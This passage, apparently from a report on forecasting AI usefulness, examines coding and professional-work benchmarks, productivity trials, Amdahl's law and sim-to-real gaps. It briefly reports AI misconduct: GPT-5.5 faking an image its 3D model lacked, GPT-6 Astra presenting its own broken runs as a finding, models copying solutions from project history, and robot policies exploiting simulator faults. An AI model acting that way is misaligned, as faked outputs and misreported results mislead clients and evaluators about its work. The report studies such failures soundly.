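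Faulty tests also make contamination worse, because a model can pass an unfair test if it has already seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not explicitly ask for, and the model recalled in its written reasoning roughly which Django release had introduced it. Every frontier model that OpenAI probed could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. Near the top of the scale, a gain of a few points may come from better memory of the benchmark, and OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on it.

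This audit also matters for the merge study, because METR assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests. METR checked this by having maintainers review 31 failed changes covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a change that maintainers would accept. That rate is far below OpenAI's 59.4%, but the two organisations measured different things. OpenAI chose problems that models often fail and asked whether the tests could reject a correct solution. METR asked whether a particular failed change was good enough to merge, and a change can fail an unfair test and still be bad. METR's sample of 27 issues is also small, and the result is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%. At that rate, METR's gap would shrink to around 12 points.

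OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same type, as a replacement. It later audited this benchmark too, and *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents under human supervision flagged 200 tasks, and software engineers flagged 249 in a separate review. Again, many of the tests were too strict. But the engineers also judged that in 9.4% of all tasks the main fault was that the tests check too little, so an incomplete fix can pass.

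The best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least 10 percentage points of the latest score must come from broken tasks. OpenAI has withdrawn its recommendation of the benchmark. According to the news site The Decoder, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped it from its coding index in June, because some models had copied the correct solution from a project's history of changes. A forecaster who corrects a coding score therefore needs to know which faults the benchmark has, since some make the score understate ability and others make it overstate ability.

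### Benchmarks built from professional work

Some newer benchmarks replace automatic tests with the judgement of someone closer to a customer. Epoch AI's *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares the three best known: the Remote Labor Index (RLI), GDPval and APEX-Agents.

The Remote Labor Index (RLI) comes from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers on Upwork had completed for paying clients, such as product animations, floor plans and musical arrangements. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work meets this standard. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the median project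 took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200.

OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations, with tasks that experts created for the benchmark, such as preparing a price quotation for medical equipment. Other experts compare the AI's output with a professional's and choose the better one or call a tie. Mercor's APEX-Agents covers investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. It gives the model a deliberately messy set of files, many of them irrelevant, and another AI model marks the answer against a list of required facts.

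| Benchmark | Tasks | Average human time | Top score | Model and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLI | 240 | 29 hours | 15.8% | Claude Fable 5, July 2026 |
| GDPval | 1,320 | 7 hours | 74% (60% wins, 14% ties) | GPT-5.2 Pro, February 2026 |
| APEX-Agents | 480 | 2 hours | 30% | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 |

The GDPval and APEX-Agents scores predate several generations of models, so today's scores are probably higher. RLI shows how quickly such figures go out of date. At its release, the best system automated 2.5% of projects. Less than eight months later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, the latter about six times the original figure.

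Part of the rise comes from better test conditions. The new runs gave each model up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications and a second AI agent to criticise its drafts. The spending limit was $150 per project for Fable 5, compared with $30 in the original tests. These conditions arguably give a fairer measure of what the model can do, but they make the trend harder to interpret. The $150 limit is also not much less than the $200 that the median client paid, and most of the results would still be unacceptable.

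The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge. It tuned the judge on four older systems until its overall pass rate matched the human figure of 3.3%, then applied it to two new models. The tuning failed on the new models. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while the human evaluators passed 6.25% and 8.33%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom that its 3D model did not contain. To catch this, the judge would have had to open and inspect the 3D file, and AI agents are still weak at that kind of work. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so its scores are useful for comparing models, but they are much too high as estimates of how much work a client would accept.

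### Why a high score would not mean a whole occupation

Brand and Burnham expect progress on these benchmarks to correlate with real usefulness, but argue that even very high scores would not show that AI can do whole jobs. Every task has one fixed set of instructions and one delivery, whereas real clients change their minds, leave things out and give feedback on drafts. RLI and GDPval also supply only the information the task needs, and none of the three requires the model to know a company's policies or strategy. If AI mastered such tasks, professionals would spend less time doing them and more on planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already do.

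The selection of tasks supports this argument. Scale Labs excluded projects that require contact with the client, physical labour or long-term evaluation, so even an RLI score of 100% would leave that work untested. However, Brand and Burnham suspect that clumsy software held the models back on RLI and APEX-Agents. If so, the early scores understated what the models could do even on the tasks included. Their argument also doesn't show that jobs would be safe. A firm whose consultants delegate most of their analysis may need fewer consultants, even if AI can't fully replace any one of them.

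Epoch AI has since tested the newest models on its own staff's work, including graphic design, data analysis and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to a human employee. Yet Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. A manager would have to find out which parts of that report were sound before using any of them.

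The same difference appears in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, a benchmark of 122 professional tasks. The leading system, Gemini 4 Carbon, scores 77.4% on average but passes only 45.9% of the tasks. Forecasters should check whether a headline figure includes credit for partly finished work, because a small rise in average quality can raise many tasks above the passing threshold at once, or none.

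Epoch's result slightly understates how much of Epoch's own work AI can do. Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If researchers drop tasks once AI can do them reliably, the average covers only the remaining tasks and can stay low even as AI does more of the job.

### Uneven performance and a user's own tasks

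AI systems are often excellent at one task and poor at another that looks similar. Researchers call this jagged performance, and because of it, two organisations can get very different results from the same model. Gans (2026) explains why an average score can mislead them in the economic theory paper *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*.

Gans imagines all possible tasks laid out along a line, with similar tasks close together. The model knows the right answers at scattered points and has to estimate everything in between. For a task at distance a from the nearest known point on one side and b from the nearest on the other, the expected squared error is

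a × b ÷ (a + b)

The error is zero at a known point and largest in the middle of a gap. Its average over a gap is one-sixth of the gap's length. Long gaps therefore increase the overall error in two ways, because more tasks fall into them and the answers there are less accurate.

Gans illustrates this with a bridge whose supports are alternately 2 metres and 8 metres apart, so the average gap is 5 metres. But someone walking across covers 20% of the distance over short gaps and 80% over long ones, so the average gap they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If the known points are scattered at random, the gap around a typical task is twice as long as the average gap. Doubling the number of known points halves every gap but leaves this ratio unchanged, which may help explain why better models still make surprising mistakes.

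The bridge example applies only to a benchmark that counts every gap equally. If a benchmark sampled tasks at random along the line, they would land in the long gaps as often as users' tasks do, and its average would be correct. Gans's revised version, *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), makes a more general argument based on the difference between a benchmark's mix of tasks and each organisation's. An organisation does worse than the benchmark implies exactly when the tasks it uses the system for most are the ones the system handles worst, and an organisation with the opposite mix does better.

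In an invented example, a coding benchmark is 80% routine repairs and 20% design work in unfamiliar code, while a firm's work is 30% routine repairs and 70% design work. Model A succeeds at 90% of the routine repairs and 40% of the design work. Weighting those rates by the firm's shares gives an estimated success rate at the firm of 0.30 × 90% + 0.70 × 40% = 55%, compared with 80% on the benchmark.

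| Invented model | Routine repairs | Design work | Benchmark score | Expected at the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 40% | 80% | 55% |
| B | 80% | 65% | 77% | 69.5% |

Model A has the higher benchmark score, but the firm should choose model B. The mix of tasks also affects how much progress the firm sees. If a new version of A raises its success rate on routine repairs from 90% to 98%, its benchmark score rises by 6.4 points, but the firm's expected success rate rises by only 2.4 points.

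This correction requires success rates for each category, which Gans recommends that AI providers publish. It also requires an honest record of the user's tasks, and it assumes that the firm's design work is about as hard as the benchmark's. Gans's papers are theoretical, so they don't show how large the error usually is.

Users can limit the damage from a model's failures if they know where it is reliable. In Gans's bridge, a person who can see the supports crosses the short gaps and avoids the long ones. The firm in the example could give model A only the routine repairs, which make up 30% of its work and where the model succeeds 90% of the time, and have people do the rest. A user who can't tell the categories apart in advance has to check everything or accept the 55% overall success rate. Gans shows that learning where a model can be trusted may be slow when tasks vary in many ways. A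 forecast based on users' early results may be too low, because some users will get better at choosing what to delegate.

### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

A 50% time horizon is even less suited to predicting dependable work than an average score is. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* derives both a model's 50% and 80% horizons from a single curve relating its chance of success to task length.

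GPT-5 has a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80% horizon is shorter, by an amount that depends on how steeply its success rate falls as tasks get longer. Suppose, for illustration, that the odds of success fall by a factor of four whenever tasks become five times longer. The odds are one to one at 50% and four to one at 80%, so the 80% horizon would be one-fifth as long, or about 27 minutes. An employer who can tolerate one failure in five would then have to plan around 27-minute tasks, and one who needs 95% reliability, or one failure in twenty, would have to plan around tasks of under 5 minutes.

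According to METR, the 50% and 80% time horizons have followed very similar trends. If they keep growing at the same rate, the 80% horizon will reach today's 50% figure after a fixed delay. If, hypothetically, the 50% horizon were five times the 80% horizon and both doubled every six months, the delay would be about 14 months. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

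A model can succeed consistently on some tasks at its 50% horizon and fail consistently on others of the same length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who can recognise the first group may already be able to depend on GPT-5 for those tasks, even well beyond its 80% horizon, while anyone else will have to check all of its work.

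The human completion times come from skilled people who were new to the task, so a two-hour task is closer to two hours' work for a new contractor than for an employee who knows the project. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that models do worse on messier tasks.

Outside software, the time a task takes humans may not predict how difficult it is for AI. The Center for AI Safety found that models' success on the Remote Labor Index (RLI) did not fall as projects took freelancers longer, so it could not calculate a meaningful time horizon. Models can fail at music transcription that a professional does quickly, yet finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. A forecaster therefore can't assume that a time horizon measured on software applies to freelance projects.

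Even software performance is becoming hard to measure for the most capable models. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart on 8 May 2026, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Scores above that level therefore can't reliably show how much two models differ, and a trend fitted through them would be unreliable too.

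## Checking whether faster tasks raise output

Even when an AI system's work is good enough to accept, it may not save time. A programmer has to describe the task, wait for the result, read it and correct it, which can take as long as writing the code by hand. The most direct test is to time people working with and without AI, which METR has done twice.

### METR's two trials

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) report the first trial in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers listed bugs and features they planned to work on, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. For almost every task, a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI. They completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each. When they could use AI, they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and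 3.7 Sonnet.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20% of it. Economics experts had forecast a time saving of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%.

The developers defined each task before the coin flip, so they couldn't make AI look productive by splitting work into more pieces or writing longer code. Earlier field studies that counted lines of code or pull requests didn't rule this out. Screen recordings show that with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. They had an average of five years' experience with codebases of around a million lines, so they knew a great deal that the AI did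 not. Becker and colleagues say that people starting new projects or working on unfamiliar code may well gain time.

The tools have changed so much since early 2025 that the slowdown is now a historical result. But the developers misjudged AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points, which is still a good reason to distrust people's reports of how much faster AI makes them.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026 (METR, 2026). The trial included 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial, who worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning developers took 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more), which means they worked about 1.22 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.82). The new developers took 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI saved no time.

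METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit because of a selection effect, an error that arises when the people or tasks measured differ from those of interest. More developers than before refused to take part because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

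Suppose (with invented numbers) that a developer has 100 tasks that would each take an hour by hand. AI saves 5% of the time on 70 of them and 60% on the other 30, so the true average saving is 21.5%. If the developer keeps 20 of those 30 tasks out of a trial, the measured saving on the remaining 80 will be only about 12%, even if the trial is run perfectly.

We don't know how much this changed METR's result. METR believes the problem affects a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, but the missing people may be the heaviest users of AI. Some participants also ran AI agents in the background while doing other work, and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. The change from 19% slower to 18% faster is therefore a poor measure of a year's progress, especially as only ten of the original 16 developers returned. METR thinks AI was probably helping developers more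 by early 2026, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more.

### Transcripts, surveys and merged code

Trials become harder to run as AI becomes more useful, so METR has also tried easier methods. In one analysis, it collected 5,305 transcripts of seven technical staff using the coding agent Claude Code in January 2026. An AI judge estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to do the same work without AI. METR divided this estimate by the time each person had spent, which it measured by counting the ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message.

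The ratios ranged from about 1.5 to 13. METR describes them as a soft upper bound on the real gain in productivity. In most of the 34 cases METR checked, the judge's estimate was longer than the human one. The transcripts also leave out everything people did without AI, and they include work that nobody would have done by hand. In eight pull requests from one staff member, this extra work made up about 47% of the estimated unaided time. If someone builds a dashboard in one hour that would have taken ten, the ratio is ten, even if the dashboard was worth little more than the hour spent on it.

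The person with the highest ratio ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the other six averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. If running agents in parallel raises productivity, a trial that times one task at a time will not measure that gain.

METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and tried to separate speed from value. The median respondent estimated that their tasks would have taken three times as long without AI. METR also asked in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times. Value is closer to what a forecaster wants to know, because a person who uses AI to do many quick but unimportant tasks gains a lot of speed but little value.

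The survey still relies on people's own judgement. On one of the value questions, respondents put the gain at 1.3 times for March 2025, when METR's first trial was measuring a slowdown, though among different people. They put it at 2 times for March 2026 and expected 2.5 times a year later. METR's own staff gave lower figures than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the trial. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR also examined seven respondents who had given at least two value estimates of tenfold or more. It could inspect public work from two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated.

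Epoch AI adapted the transcript method to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Three AI models estimated how long each merged pull request would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. Among 41 core contributors, the share of working days with at least 24 hours' worth of estimated work rose from 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to 8% a year later. The 2% figure is based on only 101 days, and the share fell below 1% in the following quarter. The rise from 1.0% in late 2025 to 8.2% in the second quarter of 2026 is better supported because those figures are based on 578 and 844 days.

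These figures describe exceptional days and do not give an average speed-up. In the latest quarter, about 75% of days still contained less than 12 hours of estimated work. The highest of the three models' estimates was also typically 2.5 times the lowest. If the true times were half the estimates, the top group would start at 12 hours of work, which a person could do unaided. Epoch AI treats the estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, because engineers without AI would have built less or built it differently.

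The results conflict less than they appear to, because METR's second trial leaves out many of the tasks that AI helps with most, while the transcripts contain only tasks that people chose to do with AI. For the increase in a programmer's useful output in early 2026, any estimate from a small gain to roughly a doubling is defensible, but a tenfold gain is not.

### Amdahl's law

Speeding up a task speeds up the whole job by less, because the rest of the job takes as long as before. Suppose the job takes one unit of time, a share p of it is coding, and AI makes coding s times faster. Coding now takes p/s and everything else still takes 1 − p, so the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

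1 ÷ [(1 − p) + p/s]

This is Amdahl's law, which Gene Amdahl used to show the limits of parallel computing. If coding takes 40% of the working time and becomes five times faster, the whole job becomes 1 ÷ (0.60 + 0.08) = 1.47 times faster. Making coding ten times faster raises that only to 1.56. Even if coding took no time, the other 60% would remain, so the job could become at most 1 ÷ 0.60 = 1.67 times faster. New work reduces the gain further. If checking the AI's code added 5% of the original working time, the fivefold improvement in coding would make the whole job only 1.37 times faster.

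The share p has to be based on how time was spent before AI. METR gives the example of a researcher who spends four hours coding with AI, at four times the unaided speed, and four hours in meetings. Without AI, the same work would have taken 16 + 4 = 20 hours instead of eight, so METR calculates an overall gain of 2.5 times. But if the researcher's days were also split evenly before AI, Amdahl's law gives a gain of 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.125) = 1.6 times. The higher figure is based on the full value of all 16 hours' worth of code, including any that the researcher would never have written by hand.

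Amdahl's law assumes that the job keeps the same mix of work. When code becomes faster to write, people may write much more of it for each hour they spend on the rest of the job. A disagreement within METR is mainly about whether this extra code is worth anything.

### Does eight times as much code double research output?

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In July, METR's Thomas Kwa argued that this implies a researcher uplift of more than two, meaning that AI helps as much as making every researcher more than twice as fast at everything.

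Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding. If every piece of research needed a fixed amount of code, Amdahl's law would let them at most double their research, and they would need only twice as much code. Eight times as much would make no sense. Kwa therefore assumes that additional code keeps helping, but by less and less, and uses a standard formula from economics called a Cobb-Douglas function:

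research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa sets it at 0.5 and assumes AI does not speed up other work, so the uplift is 8^0.5, or 2.83.

He then varies the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more code can make up for less of everything else. At an elasticity of zero, each is useless without the other, like left and right shoes. The Cobb-Douglas formula has an elasticity of one.

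| Elasticity | Coding speed-up needed for 8 times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1.0 | 8.0 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2.0 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift barely changes with how well code substitutes for other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers would have moved most of their time away from coding, and could have produced eight times as much code only if coding had become extremely fast. They would then have had much more time for other work. If code is a good substitute, they would be spending most of their time on it, and a smaller speed-up would be enough. Kwa considers elasticities of substitution below 0.5 implausible because they require such extreme speed-ups.

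The result is much more sensitive to β, which Kwa keeps at 0.5 while acknowledging substantial uncertainty about it. If researchers used to spend 40% of their time coding, the Cobb-Douglas formula gives an uplift of 2.30. The uplift falls to 2 at one-third and 1.87 at 30%.

The calculation also treats new lines of code as equal to old ones. When Kwa assumes that AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the uplift falls to between 2.33 and 2.66. AI may also use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, ten developers wrote an estimated 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI, with a range of 1.22 to 2.57. Dividing the eightfold increase by 1.83 leaves about 4.4 times as much code and lowers Kwa's range to between 1.84 and 2.08.

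Kwa doubts that wordiness explains most of the increase. AI was already writing most of the code by late 2025, when code per person had reached 2.5 times the old level, and the figure then rose to 5.8 and 8 times over the next two quarters. His argument is reasonable, but the extra code could still be of little use. Kwa acknowledges that researchers may build things they don't need, or write more code because it has become fun. His central estimate is an uplift of about 2.5.

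Nate Rush, a METR colleague who worked on the first trial, agrees that a twofold uplift is plausible but thinks Kwa infers too much from one measure. Rush suggests that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5 times. Kwa's Cobb-Douglas formula would then give an uplift of about 1.6. Rush also questions which group the figure describes, because Anthropic's average includes anyone who contributed code in the previous twelve months.

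Rush's objection is persuasive, because the calculation depends on what a typical new line is worth, and Anthropic has published no data on that. Kwa's figure of 2.83 could also be too low. It rises to 3.22 if AI makes researchers 1.3 times as productive in their other work.

Even a correct estimate of researcher uplift would not show how much faster AI is improving, since research also needs compute. Kwa cites Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that the overall speed-up is roughly the researcher uplift raised to the power 0.55, if compute stays the same. An uplift of 2.83 would then make research and development 1.77 times as fast. This is compatible with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI was well short of doubling its pace of progress.

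### What happened at a company that set out to double output

Some companies record more than lines of code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses data on 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

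Other things besides AI use changed over this period, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI. They subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use reached in April 2026, which is about half of the raw increase on a logarithmic scale. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and kept growing with further use, so a study lasting only a few weeks would have missed most of the gain.

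The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and the most productive may have used it more. Estimates of the average effect over the whole period after adoption range from 14% to 42%. The lower estimates come from methods that compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted AI, and they are not statistically significant at the 5% level. They may be too low, because these methods attribute much of the company-wide rise in early 2026 to general changes over time rather than to AI.

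He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for the industry. The company did not limit spending on AI tools and had many new codebases. Output rose by about 44% in codebases created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, where the increase could be due to chance. This fits METR's first trial, in which developers worked on large, mature projects.

Developers who know that managers count pull requests might split their work into smaller ones. This doesn't seem to have happened, because the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. But if AI writes longer code, larger pull requests don't prove that developers did more useful work. Bug fixes also grew faster than new features, and He and colleagues could not tell whether the fixes addressed old bugs or new ones that AI had introduced.

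The extra code also had to go through review. Pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of reviewers grew by a factor of only 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

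Amdahl's law implies that human review should limit the gain. The company avoided this limit partly by having people review less. The share of changes that developers had to reverse did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. However, the reversal rate would not capture slower damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain. A forecaster who treats 2.09 times as many pull requests as 2.09 times as much output is assuming that the reduction in review did no harm.

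### From written code to software that people use

Merged code still has to reach users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier. A developer from the same year might have been using AI privately, which would have hidden some of AI's effect.

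The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work alone. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a packaged version of the software.

| Stage of production | Output compared with no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
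| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by only 30%. The gains shrink in the same way within a single generation of tools. Autocomplete raised lines of code by 228%, commits by 36% and releases by 10%.

The developers were not randomly assigned to use AI, and people may adopt a tool just as a busy period starts. Demirer and colleagues tried to rule this out by requiring the matched developers to be active on the same date of the year. They also applied their method to two coding tools that don't use AI and found very small effects, which suggests that busy periods don't explain the results.

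The 180% figure averages each developer's percentage change, so occasional contributors count as much as prolific ones. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, their average gain is 55%, but together they make only 11% more commits. Demirer and colleagues found larger effects among less active developers, so total commits probably rose by less than 180%. The estimate for releases covers only the minority of developers who had made a release shortly before adopting AI. Each release may also contain more than before, in which case counting releases understates the gain. The data cover public code, which excludes most software that companies write for their own use.

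Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between code from earlier stages and the human effort needed at later ones. If 1% more code initially raises the next stage's output by 0.4%, then at that elasticity, and with no change in human effort, even unlimited code would raise the output by only 19%. Amdahl's law gives a higher limit of 67% for a 40% share because it assumes people can spend the time they save on the remaining work.

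An elasticity of 0.25 is also well below 0.5, the lowest value Kwa considers plausible. In Kwa's model, an elasticity of 0.25 would mean that Anthropic's researchers had become about 270 times faster at coding, which is hard to believe. The two elasticities describe different kinds of work, so they may differ. But if AI research has bottlenecks like those in open-source software, much of the extra code in Anthropic's eightfold increase probably has little value.

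Demirer and colleagues also checked whether people use the extra software, using data from the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and the download site SourceForge. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, sharply on Apple's store and the Chrome Web Store but hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, has not risen on any of the four. A growing share of new apps do not get even a small audience.

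The additional apps may be poor, or good ones may need more than three months to gain users. Demirer and colleagues can't yet tell which explanation is right. If good apps are slow to gain users, the apps released since mid-2025 should eventually attract more use than earlier ones had at the same age.

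## Checking whether simulated or written skill carries over to physical and clinical work

Programmers can test software on the same kind of computer that its users have, but robots and medical systems are harder to test in real conditions. Physical trials are slow and a robot's mistakes can break things, so developers do much of its training and testing in simulation. The sim-to-real gap is the drop in performance when a system trained or tested in simulation operates in the physical world. Medicine has a similar gap between answering written questions and helping a patient.

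### Why robots lose skill outside the simulator

A simulator calculates, many times a second, where everything will be next. It does this well for an arm moving through empty air. It does much worse when the arm touches something, because contact forces change abruptly and depend on properties that nobody has measured exactly. Suppose a gripper holds an object between two fingers. To keep it from slipping, each finger must press with a force of at least

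F = m × g ÷ (2 × μ)

Here m is the object's mass, g is gravitational acceleration (9.81 m/s²) and μ is the coefficient of friction between finger and object. For a 200-gram object and a coefficient of 0.5, the gripper must press with about 2.0 newtons. If the real coefficient is 0.3, it must press with about 3.3. A robot that learned to press with 2.5 newtons in a simulation using 0.5 would therefore drop the real object every time, despite never dropping the simulated one.

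Real cameras blur, the light changes, and the sensors in a robot's joints give slightly wrong positions. Each movement starts where the last one ended, so small errors accumulate. A simulator also contains only the events its designers thought to include. Engineers can undo a mistake in a simulation by restarting it, but a physical robot's mistakes can cause lasting damage, such as a broken glass.

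A robot can learn to exploit a simulator's faults. *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examined a neural network that predicts how a four-legged robot will move. It used several versions of the network to train policies, the programs that turn sensor readings into movements. Policies trained in three rebuilt versions scored between 3.79 and 5.13 in those versions, while one trained in the original scored 2.07. In a separate physics-based simulator, the higher-scoring policies fell over in every episode, while the one trained in the original fell in 10%. Because the second test was also a simulation, it doesn't show how any of the policies would do on a real robot.

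### The same robots in simulation and in reality

Researchers measure the gap directly by running the same software in simulation and on a physical robot. *SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) did this with a cheap 3D-printed arm and its digital twin, a simulation built to match the real setup. Five systems attempted the same 45 tabletop tasks in both, such as putting objects in a bin or placing one object between two others. Four were learned policies, and the fifth was a language model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which wrote code to plan the movements and called one of the policies, Galaxea 0.5, to grasp objects.

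| System | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 84% | 64% | 20 |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 67% | 53% | 13 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56% | 24% | 31 |
| π0.5 | 49% | 18% | 31 |
| MolmoAct2 | 24% | 16% | 9 |

The simulation ranked all five models correctly, but no single adjustment would have corrected its success rates. A forecaster who measured Galaxea 0.5's drop from simulation to the real arm and applied it to GR00T N1.7 would have predicted a real success rate of 42%, when the measured rate was 24%. Real trials are imprecise too. With 45 attempts, Galaxea 0.5's true success rate on the real arm could be anywhere from about 39% to 67%.

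Many of the failures on the bin tasks happened because the real plastic bin was far lighter than the simulated one, so the arm moved it more easily. An attempt fails if the bin moves more than half an inch. GR00T N1.7 put a single object in the bin in nine of nine simulated attempts and three of nine real ones.

The success rates also leave out the time the language model takes to compute. The simulator pauses during that time, and the real arm held still without the wait counting toward its time limit. A typical attempt on the real arm took 197 seconds with the language model and 38 seconds with Galaxea 0.5 alone. The slower speed might be acceptable for tidying a desk but not for working on a conveyor belt.

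Hickok's advice to read simulated success rates as an upper bound fits this simulator but not all others. In *DREAM* (2026), simulated success was mostly 7 to 14 points below real success. In *SimFoundry* (2026), one policy succeeded at stacking dishes in 100% of real attempts but only 34% of simulated ones. Both simulations underestimated real success, so a forecaster who automatically lowered their results would have been even further off.

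Rankings of robot policies usually carry over from simulation to real robots better than success rates do. In *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026), the better of two policies also scored higher in simulation in eight of nine comparisons, although the simulated success rates were wrong by 31 points on average. But rankings don't always carry over. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared the order of five policies in three existing simulators with their order in 1,115 runs on real robots. A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, and swapping two neighbours among five policies lowers it to 0.9. The average correlations for the three simulators were 0.40, 0.58 and 0.70. Briefly training the policies in the best simulator before testing them there raised its correlation to 0.875. Some of the disagreement is probably noise, since each policy had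 only five real runs per task and condition.

Simulated and real results tend to agree most closely when the simulation copies one known scene. *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) built simulations of soft objects to match a real setup and found correlations with real success of at least 0.897. In *X2Real* (2026), the correlation between simulated and real success was 0.96 for general handling tasks but 0.74 once the researchers included tasks that need precise movements. *AnyRank* (2026) concludes that existing simulators predict real performance only weakly over large and varied sets of starting conditions. In one of its comparisons the overall correlation was high, but mainly because of a single outlying policy. Homes and workplaces vary far more than a single copied scene, so a forecast about household robots should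 give these less favourable results more weight.

### Self-driving cars

Self-driving has the longest record of simulation alongside real use. By 2021, Alphabet's robotaxi company Waymo had driven about 20 billion miles in simulation, roughly a thousand times its total on public roads. It did not announce its first million miles without a human driver until February 2023. Waymo (2023) describes two collisions in those miles serious enough for drivers to report to the police.

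A self-driving car's simulated miles aren't equivalent to miles on the road. Engineers can replay a near miss thousands of times, with the pedestrian stepping out a little earlier each time, so a simulated mile may be more useful than a real one on an empty road. But the simulated pedestrian does only what the engineers' model of pedestrians allows. The total number of simulated miles therefore measures how much computing the company has done, and is only weak evidence of how many of the surprises on real streets the car can handle.

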